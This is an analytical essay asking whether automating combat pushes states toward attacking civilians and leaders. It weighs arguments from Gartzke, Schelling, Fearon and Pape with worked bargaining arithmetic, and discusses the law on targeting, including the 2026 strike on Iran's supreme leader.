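# Does automating the battlefield push warfare toward targeting civilians and leaders?

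## The claim and how it can be tested

Automating the battlefield means replacing soldiers in combat with machines. Armies have tried this since at least the Second World War, when German troops steered the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle full of explosive, towards tanks and bunkers by remote control. In this century American crews have flown armed Predator and Reaper aircraft over Pakistan and Yemen from bases far away, and Russia and Ukraine now attack each other with enormous numbers of cheap drones. Much of the public debate about such weapons is about whether a machine can tell a farmer with a gun from a soldier, and who is responsible if it kills the wrong person. Fewer writers have examined how war changes when an army has few soldiers at the front left to lose. Several of them expect that if destroying machines does not hurt anyone enough to settle a war, the warring sides will attack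 civilians and leaders instead.

### Who makes the claim, and in what form

The political scientist Erik Gartzke gave the fullest version of the argument in *Blood and robots* (2019). He argues that wars end when one side learns how much the other is willing to suffer, and that losing robots reveals little about this. In a one-sided automated war, where one side fights with machines and the other with people, the weaker side has no enemy soldiers within reach. It must give in or attack the "leadership, logistics, allies and ultimately the populations" of the stronger power. In a two-sided automated war, where both sides fight mainly with machines, one robot army eventually destroys the other, but the loser can still refuse to concede and start building more robots. The winner must then offer generous terms or attack more kinds of targets, perhaps beginning with factories and ending with people.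 The loser also has its own reasons to attack something other than robots. Gartzke allows that machines alone might settle a dispute over very limited stakes, and that a power that barely cares about a war might quit after losing enough equipment.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, make this prediction only for wars in which one side has autonomous weapons. They expect the side without them to turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because it can no longer deter or retaliate by killing soldiers. In wars between equals, they fear that low-level clashes will become easier to start and then grow. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that the new weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers would, so the extra civilian deaths they have in mind would come from the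 opponent's response. They cite earlier scholarship for this claim and offer no cases.

Michael Ferguson, a US Army major and historian, states the claim most bluntly. He argues in *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) that killing humans "will still be the objective" because human suffering moves political will more than anything else does. His examples only partly fit the claim. In the My Lai massacre of 1968, an American company killed between 350 and 500 Vietnamese villagers after mines, booby traps and snipers had killed four of its men and wounded thirty-eight in three months. Soldiers who could not find their enemy attacked civilians instead, which is close to what the claim describes, but their motive looks more like rage than strategy, and no robots were involved. In another example, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot in 2024 to assassinate Armin Papperger, the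 head of a German firm that was arming Ukraine. Russia had hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers to target when its agents planned the killing, so a wish to cut off weapons explains the plot at least as well as a shortage of troops at the front would.

The drone analyst Zak Kallenborn makes a narrower claim in *In a Robot War, Kill the Humans* (Defense One, 2020). He argues that attackers will hunt the people who run, repair and build the machines, because a lost robot costs money, whereas trained operators and maintainers are scarce. He adds that the safer soldiers seem, the greater the shock at home when one dies.

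All these versions cover the weaker side in a one-sided war, but the much bolder prediction that both sides in a two-sided war will attack each other's civilians is mostly Gartzke's. Leaders get little attention in any version. Gartzke lists them once among the weaker side's targets, then writes almost entirely about civilians and industry. Yet attacks on civilians and attacks on leaders need not increase together, because they serve different purposes. Killing civilians is meant to pressure a government into changing its decisions, while killing a leader removes someone who makes them. A state that can reach the enemy's cabinet with precise missiles might therefore see less reason to bomb the enemy's cities.

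### Coercion, conquest and the machines

Conquest is taking a thing by force, while coercion is using threats or force to make an opponent choose to comply. In Gartzke's illustration, a mugger who demands money is coercing the victim, even if he throws a punch, as long as the victim decides whether to hand it over. Knocking the victim out and emptying his pockets is conquest. Robots might conquer perfectly well, because an army of machines does not need the loser's consent to hold a province it has seized. The claim therefore applies when the winner wants something that only the loser can give, such as a change of policy or a signature on a peace agreement.

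Scholars usually divide coercion by what it works on:

- **Punishment** hurts the population or economy until the government gives in.
- **Denial** destroys the opponent's ability to reach its goals by fighting.
- **Decapitation** kills, captures or cuts off the opponent's leaders.

In these terms, the claim is that automation makes denial a poor way to end wars and so pushes states towards punishment and decapitation. How far it pushes them depends on resolve, meaning how much loss a side will accept for what is in dispute. One bomb can serve several purposes. A power station that runs both an air-defence radar and the heating in a block of flats is a dual-use target, meaning it serves both soldiers and civilians, and a strike on it may be denial, punishment or both.

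Automated weapons also differ in how much a person controls them. A person steers and fires a remotely operated weapon from a distance, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, draws on similar wording from the US Department of Defense. The boundary is not always clear in practice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human-in-the-loop" has come to include a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. The distinction matters to the claim because it affects which people an enemy can still reach. Remote operation leaves crews to hunt, often not far behind the front, which fits Kallenborn's version. Gartzke's scenario, with no human targets on the battlefield, requires either a great deal of autonomy or crews who sit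 very far away.

### Which attacks count

The claim is about civilian victimization, a term political scientists use for a strategy of attacking civilians deliberately or indiscriminately. In a deliberate attack, the attacker chooses civilians as the target. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker fires without distinguishing them from combatants. The term excludes incidental harm, in which the attacker aims at something military and kills civilians nearby. Death tolls are a bad measure of victimization because they include these incidental deaths. Gartzke maintains that coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan killed far more civilians by accident than al-Qaeda killed on purpose. Intent is also hard to judge from outside. In the Second World War, Allied air forces sent hundreds of bombers against installations inside cities, knowing that few bombs would hit their targets, and could still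 say that they were not aiming at the residents.

Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Attackers may target combatants, meaning members of the armed forces other than medics and chaplains, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, and must not attack if they expect incidental harm to civilians out of proportion to the military gain. A uniformed drone pilot is therefore a lawful target, even at a desk. A drone factory is too, but on the usual reading its engineers remain civilians whose deaths the attacker has to weigh. If automation only moved attacks from infantry to drone crews, that would bear out Kallenborn's claim but lend little support to the claim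 about civilians.

The same rules apply to leaders, regardless of their political prominence. The lawyers Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt examined how in Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* (2026), after the American and Israeli campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader on 28 February 2026. Saddam Hussein held the rank of field marshal and was a combatant. A civilian minister who approves particular strikes takes a direct part in hostilities and loses protection while doing so. The British monarch is commander-in-chief, but that title alone does not make the monarch a lawful target. Milanovic and Schmitt disagree about a designated commander-in-chief who regularly directs operations. Schmitt considers such a leader a member of the armed forces, whereas Milanovic considers them a civilian unless the military has them on its rolls. Both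 think Khamenei was a lawful target, though they add a caveat about timing to the argument that he was directly participating in hostilities. Both also think the war itself was illegal under the UN Charter.

In *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion*, the Israeli military (IDF) based its legal case for targeting Khamenei on his role as commander-in-chief. Usher (2026), in *Killing Khamenei*, objects that this reasoning exposes every head of state with a similar title to attack, and Jachec Neale, in *Targeting State and Political Leadership in Armed Conflicts*, had likewise warned against treating all commanders-in-chief as lawful targets. The objection is strong against an argument from title alone, but weaker against Milanovic and Schmitt, who look at what the leader actually does. Legality does not settle whether a strike fits the claim, because a lawful strike on a president could still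 be an instance of the shift that Gartzke describes.

### What would count for and against it

The claim is right only if attacks move away from the front because soldiers are leaving it. It is harder to show this cause than to show that attacks have moved. Good evidence would include attacks on cities or leaders that come after automation, are heaviest where machines have replaced the most soldiers, and decrease if soldiers return. Records of commanders giving the lack of human targets as their reason would be even better.

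Several other explanations predict attacks on civilians even without automation, and some come from the claim's own proponents. Ferguson argues that governments fighting for survival drop their scruples, and cites the firebombing of Tokyo. Gartzke notes that a conqueror who wants land may kill or expel the people on it. Longer weapon range is another possible explanation. *Beyond the Body Count* (Global Security Review, 2026) points out that missiles and one-way attack drones now endanger people far behind the front. *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a war reporter's commentary, blames the drone race in Ukraine for eroding the distinction between civilians and combatants.

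| What drives the attacks | When they should rise | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers leaving the front (the claim) | As machines replace soldiers | Attacks ease if soldiers return |
| Desperation | When a side is losing or fears for its survival | Attacks rise just as much while soldiers fill the front |
| Annexation | When a side wants land without its inhabitants | Attacks cluster on the disputed land, and ground troops carry out many of them |
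| Range | When a side gains weapons that reach cities | Attacks follow reach, whatever happens at the front |
| Inaccuracy | When weapons cannot hit military targets | Attacks fall as precision improves |
| Eroding restraint | When a drone race makes killing near the front routine | Civilians die alongside soldiers, whom attackers still pursue |

Real wars will mix these. Automation and range are especially hard to separate because the same drone often provides both. Gartzke suggests that victors who annex territory may have less reason to drive out its population once military power comes from factories instead of young men. Automation could therefore reduce expulsions while increasing another kind of violence against civilians.

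It is also possible that automation does not shift attacks toward civilians or leaders. A Hoover Institution essay predicts that drones will fight drones and the more advanced side will win, and *The Paradox of Power* (2019), a law review article, finds that liberal democracies take more care to spare civilians than they did in earlier wars, even as their weapons grow more destructive. If they are right, attacks on civilians should stay flat or fall as armies automate. This is hard to test because some opponents of a robot army will give in without a fight. The recorded wars will then involve the most determined opponents, who might have attacked civilians anyway.

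### What each kind of evidence can show

No war has yet been fought without human combatants, so all the evidence on this claim is indirect. Gartzke wrote in 2019 that no such war had occurred, and according to Global Security Review in August 2026, recent conflicts were approaching that threshold but had not reached it.

Theory can be used to check whether the argument is consistent and which assumptions it depends on, but not how often those assumptions hold. The history of bombing covers a century of attempts to coerce from a distance. It is an imperfect match because the bombing states spared their own soldiers while the enemy still had armies in the field, whereas the claim concerns an enemy with no soldiers to target. Statistical studies that compare many wars are the best evidence on desperation and annexation, but they cannot be used to estimate the effect of full automation because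 none of those wars had it. Studies of killing leaders can show whether the tactic works, and hence whether a rational state would switch to it, but not whether automation prompts the switch. Recent drone wars come closest to the conditions in the claim, but every rival explanation is also present in them, which makes the effect of automation hard to isolate.

Experiments and simulations can change the weapons while holding the rest of the war constant, which history cannot do, but nobody in them is at war. Different methods can also produce different results, as in the RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), which examines the related question of whether robots make war more likely. Its game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country suggested that autonomous weapons could raise the odds of war by improving the prospects of success, lowering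 the economic cost and increasing the political benefits of fighting. The same project found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention, and that moral arguments affected that support the most.

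## Why destroying machines might not settle a war

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling had already drawn much the same distinction as Gartzke between conquest, which he calls brute force, and coercion, which relies on the power to hurt. Hurting people helps a state only if the victims, or whoever governs them, change their behaviour to avoid more of it, which is why he writes that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". To use that power, a state has to know what its enemy treasures and convince the enemy that complying will stop the pain.

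The same shelling can be brute force or coercion, as Schelling illustrates with the battle of Verdun in the First World War. German commanders were using brute force if they wanted to remove the French infantry as an obstacle, and coercion if they wanted the deaths of so many sons and husbands to make France sue for peace. If machines had held the French trenches, the Germans could still have cleared a path by destroying them, but they could hardly have hoped to break French morale that way. Schelling writes that a threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle", though he was discussing drivers competing for space on a road. The claim is too strong for war, because the vehicle's owner may hate to lose it. Much of Gartzke's argument depends on how much the owner minds the loss.

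Schelling's explanation of attacks on civilians, however, does not depend on automation. He argues that armies in both world wars mostly fought each other because they could do little decisive harm to the enemy's people until they had beaten the troops in between. Nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them let a state hurt a population without winning first. This is the range explanation, and automation would only add to it by making the enemy's army less rewarding to attack. He also thinks hurting people serves a purpose when they have some influence over whether the war continues. Eighteenth-century monarchs gained little by harming the peasants of a disputed province, because the peasants had no say in the war and their farms were part of the prize.

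### Why cheap wars can be hard to avoid

War wastes lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it would eventually produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they fight anyway.

In Fearon's model, states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as land. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war does harm worth cA to A and cB to B. This harm is measured relative to the value of the stake, so it counts as large in a war over something trivial even if few people die. On average, A gets p − cA from fighting and will refuse any deal that gives it less. B gets 1 − p − cB, so it will let A have at most p + cB. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB to war, provided that they can divide the thing at stake, agree on p and do not enjoy gambling.

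Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war against B (p = 0.6), and fighting would cause losses of 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B. They can then settle on any share for A between 0.45 and 0.80. If machines do the fighting and cut the losses to 0.03 and 0.04, the range shrinks to between 0.57 and 0.64. In this model, a deal always exists as long as fighting causes both sides some loss, so smaller losses alone do not cause war.

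When machines do the fighting, the two sides have less room to disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 65%, while B puts A's chance at 55%. If soldiers fight, A needs a share of at least 0.50 and B will concede up to 0.75, so they can still agree. If machines fight, A needs at least 0.62 and B will concede no more than 0.59, so no split satisfies both. A deal is possible only if the gap between their estimates is smaller than their combined costs of fighting, which means less than 35 percentage points with soldiers and less than 7 with machines.

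A and B could correct each other's mistakes by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". States are more likely to believe a signal that a less determined government would be reluctant to send, such as mobilising troops or making a public commitment that a leader cannot break without political damage.

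Uncertainty about the other side's costs can lead to war. Suppose A and B agree on p, but A does not know how much B would mind a war. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Fearon proves that if A's costs are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. The table applies his formula to the costs used above, with the added assumption that A thinks all values of B's cost from zero to twice the average are equally likely.

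| Who fights | A's cost | B's cost, as far as A knows | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on both sides | 0.15 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.725 | 31% |
| Machines for A, soldiers for B | 0.03 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.785 | 46% |
| Machines on both sides | 0.03 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.625 | 31% |

When only A automates, it demands more, because it would now lose little in a war if B refused, and the risk of war rises by about half. When both automate, the risk returns to its original level, because A's uncertainty about how much B would lose in a war has shrunk in proportion to A's own losses. So the common worry that cheap robots make war more likely holds up well when only one side automates. When both do, the risk depends on whether their mistakes about each other shrink along with their losses. Mistakes about strength probably would not, because generals know less about weapons that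 nobody has used in a major war.

In the model, A also has a reason to threaten civilians. The most B will concede is p + cB, so A gains by raising cB. If A can threaten B's cities with damage worth 0.16, the most B will concede rises from 0.64 back to 0.80, where it stood when B had soldiers to lose.

### What a battle between robots reveals

Gartzke applies this reasoning to how wars end. The two sides learn as they fight, and they can stop once they agree on what more fighting would bring. To agree, they have to learn both who is stronger and how much each is willing to bear. He illustrates the difference with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation, and the citizens counted as dead walk into disintegration booths. Such a war would reveal resolve, because people really die, but not which planet has the better forces. A battle between robot armies shows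 whose forces are better, but it reveals little about resolve unless the wrecked machines are worth a lot compared with what is at stake.

One argument is that losing robots usually will not be costly enough to end a war, since states buy them partly to make war cheaper. The price of a machine is fairly predictable, so if both sides can foresee the expense, they can account for it in a deal and avoid the war. If they fight anyway, they probably disagree about something harder to estimate, such as how much the stake matters to each of them or how many lives it is worth, and destroying robots does little to resolve that disagreement.

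Whether B settles therefore depends largely on why the war began. If A and B fought because each expected to win, the defeat of B's robots corrects B's mistake and gives it a reason to settle. Robert Pape's theory that coercion works mainly through denial also suggests that B would settle. The dispute remains unsettled mainly if the two sides had misjudged each other's resolve. Fearon provides some support for the view that this is the usual mistake. He knew of no international crisis in which leaders had clearly lowered their estimate of their own military chances because the other side stood firm, although they often revised their views of its willingness to fight. But he was writing about crises before the fighting starts, and leaders would find it harder to dismiss the loss of an army than a diplomat's tough talk.

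A government that loses machines instead of soldiers could keep fighting much longer. Suppose it values what it is fighting for at 100 and quits once its total losses reach that figure. If it loses 8 a month, mostly in soldiers' lives, it quits after 12.5 months. If it loses only machines worth 1 a month, it can fight for 100 months, or more than eight years. If the enemy also strikes its cities from the start, raising its monthly losses from 1 to 6, it quits after about 17 months.

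Strikes on cities also let the enemy learn sooner how much the government values the stake. Suppose the enemy does not know whether that value is 50 or 100. A government that valued the stake at 50 and was losing 8 a month would give up after about six months, so one still fighting in the seventh month must value it at 100. If the government is losing only machines, the enemy has to wait 50 months to find out. Strikes on cities shorten the wait to a little over eight months.

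These numbers depend on assuming that losses are steady, that lives, machines and damaged cities can be measured on one scale, and that the government neither wins nor runs out of machines before it gives up. They also depend on assuming that the government quits once its total losses reach a fixed limit. A purely rational government would ignore past losses and consider only whether another month of fighting was worth the further losses. The most doubtful assumption is that the stake stays at 100 while bombs fall on the government's own cities. If anger raised the stake to 150, the government would last 25 months, and at 600 the bombing would not shorten the war. The calculation also treats deaths like any other loss. A government that lost machines worth 8 a month would also quit after 12.5 months, so the argument requires machine losses to be small relative to the stake, in addition to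 sparing lives.

### When only one side has machines

Gartzke argues that in a one-sided automated war, the side with robots can hurt its enemy but has trouble showing resolve, because it risks only equipment. The side with people shows resolve by accepting deaths, but its losses do not hurt the enemy. It can also infer from the enemy's use of robots that the enemy is probably very sensitive to casualties and may have entered the war only because robots let it fight without risking its people. A modest number of deaths might therefore be enough to make the enemy withdraw. Since the enemy has only replaceable machines on the battlefield, the side with people would have to inflict those deaths elsewhere.

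The targets on Gartzke's list are not equivalent. Many of the people who run or supply a war are military personnel, and an attacker who could reach enough of them might never turn to civilians. Gartzke lists populations last, and his reasoning leads to attacks on them only if the other targets are too few, too well protected or too far away.

His example of a strong power giving up after a few deaths is Somalia, where the forces of the warlord Muhamed Farrah Aidid killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu and persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. The case supports the idea that a few deaths can end a war that a strong power does not much care about. But the dead were soldiers killed in battle, so the case does not show that killing American civilians at home would have worked as well. Such an attack might have made Americans care far more about Somalia.

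Gartzke also expects the weaker side to avoid decisive battles and try to prolong the war, hiding its fighters in cities to reduce the robots' advantages. This puts its own civilians in greater danger, even if the stronger side never targets them. So a one-sided automated war could kill many of the weaker side's civilians, although the claim about deliberate targeting mainly concerns civilians on the side with robots.

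The legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a moral version of the problem in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). On the traditional view, soldiers may kill one another because each puts the other in danger. A side that fights without risk loses this justification. Kahn concludes that its wars must become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control decisions to use force. Robert Mark Simpson (2015) considers a war between a "Superpower" and an "Underdog". If the Underdog poses no threat to the Superpower, the usual argument for killing the Underdog's fighters no longer applies.

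Kahn is concerned with what the safe side may do, while Gartzke predicts what its weaker enemy will do. Kahn's rules would hold the safe side to the standard of police officers, who may not shoot people merely for belonging to a hostile group. Gartzke points out that the ban on killing civilians mostly restrains the weaker side, since civilians may be the only people it can still hurt. He expects automation to erode inhibitions about attacking them. But if the weaker side does turn to terrorism, it becomes dangerous again, and the stronger side recovers much of its justification for killing in self-defence, which weakens the case for Kahn's rules.

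### When both sides have machines

In Gartzke's case where both sides fight with robots, the side whose robots lose can still refuse to concede, just as Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait under coalition bombing in 1991. Gartzke identifies two reasons for the winner to widen its attacks, and they lead to different targets.

One reason is that the loser might sign a peace agreement and break it once its factories have replaced the lost machines. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Powell (2006) argues that commitment problems may explain wars that theories about missing information explain poorly. A winner worried about rearmament needs to destroy or control the loser's factories, and killing the loser's civilians would not help much. If robots also staff the factories,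 the winner might not have to kill anyone.

The other reason is that the losing government can refuse the winner's demands. Even with no robots and no prospect of building any, Gartzke writes, it "can still say 'no'". He argues that the winner will then have to take human lives to make it agree, which turns an attack on industry into an attack on people. The winner can skip this step if its undefeated army can simply seize what it wants.

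Gartzke also expects the losing side to change targets, because it should do better in another kind of contest. By the earlier arithmetic, though, switching may not help. Suppose A values the stake at 100 and B values it at 60. If each loses machines worth 1 a month, B quits first, after 60 months. If both start bombing cities and each loses 6 a month, B still quits first, after 10 months. B gains from the switch only if it can inflict losses of more than 10 a month on A while still losing only 6 itself. A side that knows it is less determined should therefore leave cities alone. In a real war, neither side can be sure which is less determined, so each may attack cities in the hope that the other will quit first.

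When two sides can strike each other's cities, they also have a reason for restraint that Gartzke says little about. Schelling, writing about nuclear strategy, observes that a threat to destroy a city is useful only while the city still stands, and that each side may spare the other's people to protect its own. Robot armies would not remove this incentive, although Gartzke cites the Allied bombing in the Second World War as a case of principled governments abandoning restraint.

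### How a war of machines could end anyway

Gartzke concedes that losing machines can be enough to settle a war when the stakes are low. In the arithmetic above, a government that valued the stake at only 10 would quit after 10 months of losing machines worth 1 a month. He also expects automation to make small, low-intensity clashes much more frequent, perhaps almost continuous between rivals, because governments will risk machines over matters that would not justify risking soldiers. These are the disputes that machine losses are most likely to settle. Automation could therefore lead to more wars but a smaller share in which civilians are targeted, although he warns that some skirmishes will escalate.

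A threat may also be enough to make the loser concede. In a footnote, Gartzke accepts that a loser should, strictly speaking, concede once it understands that the winner is willing to inflict enough harm, whether or not the winner does so. This point is central for Schelling, who notes that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, and that "it was violence that made the Danes submit." If losers of robot wars behave like the Danes, automation would lead states to rely more on threats against civilians without killing many of them. Winners would carry out the killing when losers did not believe the threat. A robot army can attack a defenceless city at little risk to its owners, so the loser would mostly doubt whether the winner is ruthless enough.

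A government can also show its resolve by taking on burdens itself. It can use several of the costly signals that Fearon lists, such as spending heavily on weapons, stationing troops abroad or staking its leaders' reputations on the outcome. It could even send soldiers back to the front. These measures show determination without bombing anyone, although they do less to wear down the enemy's resolve.

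States might also decline to risk their robots. Britain and Germany spent fortunes on battle fleets before the First World War and then mostly kept them in port, because neither would accept losing them. If automated forces become that valuable, Gartzke suggests, governments may return to fighting with people or not fight at all. Either outcome might spare civilians. This scenario would also reverse his usual assumption that states can easily accept losing machines.

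Occupation is the biggest problem for the two-sided prediction. Suppressing a population used to take many soldiers, and Gartzke thinks the need for so many troops helped end colonial rule and discouraged later conquests. He expects cheap ground robots to patrol occupied territory for much less, and notes that Israel already uses remotely controlled systems to patrol its borders. If he is right, a state that has destroyed its enemy's robots could drive on to the capital. As occupation gets cheaper, winners would need to bomb cities less often to force a surrender.

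Some aims would still require cooperation. Schelling writes that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration", and a robot patrol cannot make officials govern or engineers work by force alone. But an occupier can threaten them until they do, and Schelling adds that an occupied country may be quiet because the occupier threatens violence skilfully enough not to have to use it. Easier occupation might therefore replace bombing with intimidation and reprisals on the street, which would still harm civilians but would be very different from a campaign against cities. Gartzke's two-sided prediction is therefore most plausible in a stand-off war, in which aircraft, missiles and drones do the fighting while the ground armies are not in contact. If a sea or several countries lie between the enemies, the winner may be able to reach the loser's cities but not occupy them.

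## Why automation might send attacks elsewhere

Even if destroying robots does not end a war, cities may not be the next best target. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape argues that governments in conventional wars give in when they lose hope of getting what they are fighting for, and seldom because their civilians are suffering. If so, an attacker facing an army of machines should concentrate on the machines and whatever keeps them running. Automation may also remove some of the old reasons for bombing civilians, or draw attacks towards headquarters and data.

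### Losing the means to win

Pape describes a government's choice between resisting and conceding with a formula:

R = B·p(B) − C·p(C)

- **R** is the value of resistance. The government concedes when it falls below zero.
- **B** is the benefit of resisting, meaning how much more the government values its present position than the one it would have after conceding.
- **p(B)** is the probability of securing that benefit by continuing to resist.
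- **C** is the potential cost of resisting.
- **p(C)** is the probability of suffering that cost.

Suppose a government holds a province worth 100 to it, has an even chance of keeping it, and will certainly suffer losses of 30 if it fights on. Resistance is worth 100 × 0.5 − 30, or 20, so it fights. If the enemy then destroys most of its army and cuts its chance of keeping the province to 10%, resistance is worth −20 and it should concede. Losing an army of robots lowers that chance just as losing an army of soldiers does, because the government needed those forces to hold the province.

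Pape thinks attackers can rarely change B, which leaves them three options. Punishment raises C, a risk strategy raises p(C) by gradually escalating attacks on civilians, and denial lowers p(B). He expects the risk strategy to work even less well than punishment because the victims have time to adapt and may mistake restraint for weakness. He also counts killing large numbers of soldiers as punishment when the aim is to exploit a country's sensitivity to casualties. In his terms, automation removes that kind of punishment but leaves denial available.

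Denial might even work better against machines. Pape finds that it works best against armies that depend on a steady flow of fuel, ammunition and orders, and poorly against guerrillas, who need little of these. A robot army would need power, spare parts and often a radio link, so it should be closer to those armies than to guerrillas.

By the same formula, though, a government with robots could be harder to persuade. In the example, the government concedes once its chance of keeping the province drops below 30%. If it fights with machines and would lose only 5 by continuing, it holds out until its chance drops below 5%. If it would lose nothing by continuing, it would have no reason to concede even when it was certain of defeat. This is the government Gartzke describes, which can still refuse to concede. Pape would reply that a government always loses something by fighting on, since a war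 disrupts the economy and kills civilians even when nobody aims at them. But some of the losses he relies on come from military operations, and robots are meant to reduce those.

Whether denial works also depends on what the war is about. *'Bombing to Win' at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) recounts an objection by John Warden, an American air-war planner, that many conflicts concern more than territory. A government needs an army to hold a province, but it doesn't need one to refuse to change its foreign policy or to refuse to hand over a fugitive. Destroying its robots would barely change p(B) in those disputes. Pape's theory is therefore weakest when the winner needs the loser's cooperation, which is also when Gartzke's argument applies.

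Denial may not bring quick results either, according to Pape. He finds that governments rarely surrender their homeland and usually concede so late that the attacker avoids only the last round of fighting. Governments delay because leaders fear losing office or standing trial, and because armed forces hide bad news. Automation could lengthen the delay, because a government can conceal wrecked robots more easily than dead soldiers, whose families will notice.

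A state might also bomb cities even if Pape is right that this seldom works. He describes the belief that coercion depends on hurting civilians as the accepted wisdom, and says that leaders very often overestimate their chances of coercing an opponent. In a one-sided automated war, the weaker side may be unable to destroy the enemy's machines or factories but still able to plant a bomb in a market. It might try this even though Pape's theory gives reason to expect such attacks to fail.

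### Stocks, factories and anger

In the earlier arithmetic, a government that valued the stake at 100 and lost machines worth 1 a month could fight for 100 months. That assumed it never ran out of machines. Suppose instead that its whole fleet is worth 20 and its factories replace 0.5 a month. The fleet shrinks by 0.5 a month and is gone in 40 months. If the enemy destroys the factories at the start, the fleet is gone in 20 months.

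Strikes on cities raise the government's losses to 6 a month, so it quits after about 17 months. That is slightly sooner than with strikes on factories, but only if the government still values the stake at 100. If the bombing doubles that value, it lasts about 33 months. Even a rise to 120 would cancel the advantage of striking cities, because the government would then last 20 months.

The table shows how the best target changes with fleet size and the production rate. Each figure is the number of months until the government gives in, assuming it does so when it runs out of machines or when its losses equal the value of the stake.

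| Fleet and monthly production | Attack the robots only | Destroy the factories too | Bomb cities, stake unchanged | Bomb cities, stake doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet of 20, rebuilding 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 17 | 33 |
| Fleet of 60, rebuilding 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 17 | 33 |
| Fleet of 20, rebuilding 1 | 100 | 20 | 17 | 33 |

Factories are a poor target when the government has enough machines to fight for years without them, and a good target when production is high, because a fleet that replaces all its losses never runs out. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of factory strikes because they assume the attacker destroys the factories on the first day. If that took a year, the fleet of 20 that rebuilds 0.5 a month would last 26 months instead of 20.

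This pattern fits Pape's argument that bombing industry can weaken an army in a long war of attrition but rarely affects the battlefield in wars shorter than six months to a year. In the example, a fleet of 20 could fight for a year without any factories and still have 8 left. Cheap drones might considerably shorten the time before the loss of factories affects the battlefield. An army that used up its whole stock every two months would run out of drones two months after losing its factories.

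Factories may be hard to disable permanently. Pape finds that attackers usually fail to stop production by destroying one critical component, because industries find substitutes. When Germany ran short of tanks in 1944 and 1945, for example, it made more use of anti-tank weapons that infantry could carry. In a long war, Pape prefers attacking the transport network that carries materials to every factory. Small drone workshops scattered across a city could be harder to find, although they would also need deliveries.

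How people react to bombing is the least certain part of the calculation. Pape thinks that light bombing tends to make people angry and eager for reprisals, that heavy bombing leaves them apathetic and preoccupied with survival, and that neither makes them overthrow their government. The assumption that bombing doubles the stake is therefore more plausible for occasional drone raids than for the destruction of whole districts. But Pape also doubts that conventional bombs can hurt a modern state enough to overcome its resolve. If strikes on cities added only 2 a month to the government's losses from destroyed machines, instead of 5, it would last 33 months even if the strikes made no one angry.

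Even if attackers prefer factories and power stations to homes, civilians will still suffer. Pape points out that housing, railways and industry often stand close together. Most military and government facilities have their own generators, so a power cut mainly stops water pumps, refrigerators and civilian businesses. Armies usually get priority for oil, so a shortage affects heating and food deliveries first. An attacker that blacks out a city in a short war, knowing this will barely affect the enemy's army, is punishing civilians, even if it calls the power station a military target.

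### Reasons to leave civilians alone

Pape gives some support to the idea that a threat alone may make the loser of a robot war concede. He excludes bargaining with a defeated enemy from his study of coercion because it "nearly always succeeds", since the victor can do unlimited harm while losing little.

Whether a threat is enough depends on how thoroughly the winner has beaten the loser and on what the winner wants. Pape is describing a government that can no longer organise serious resistance, but the loser of a stand-off war may have no drones left and still have millions of people who could fight an invader. It may also prefer being bombed to accepting the winner's terms. Pape himself argues that governments will not surrender when surrender would be worse for them than fighting on. In its writing on the 2026 war with Iran, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites research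 on thirty unequal conflicts involving the United States between 1918 and 2003. Coercion most often failed when American demands threatened the weaker state's survival. A threat might therefore be enough to get a border changed, but probably not to get a government removed.

Robots could also weaken one of the usual motives for attacking civilians. The political scientist Alexander Downes argues that states do so largely out of desperation, to avoid defeat or to save their own soldiers in a long and bloody war. According to Pape, Britain and the United States both bombed Germany in the Second World War to avoid a long land campaign. A government that can send robots to fight on the ground has fewer soldiers' lives to save by bombing cities.

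But a government would still fear defeat, and the wish to save its soldiers could return as a motive. In the example, the government with a fleet of 20 runs out of machines after 40 months. If it will not concede, it then has to send people to the front or find another way to hurt the enemy. Robots may only delay the point at which bombing cities looks like a way to save soldiers.

Armies with accurate weapons, which often come with automation, have another reason for restraint. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that armed forces once used area bombing because their bombs could not hit a particular target. With guided weapons, smaller forces can do the same work. An air force that can destroy a drone depot with one missile gains little militarily by flattening the district around it, so it gives up less by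 sparing the residents.

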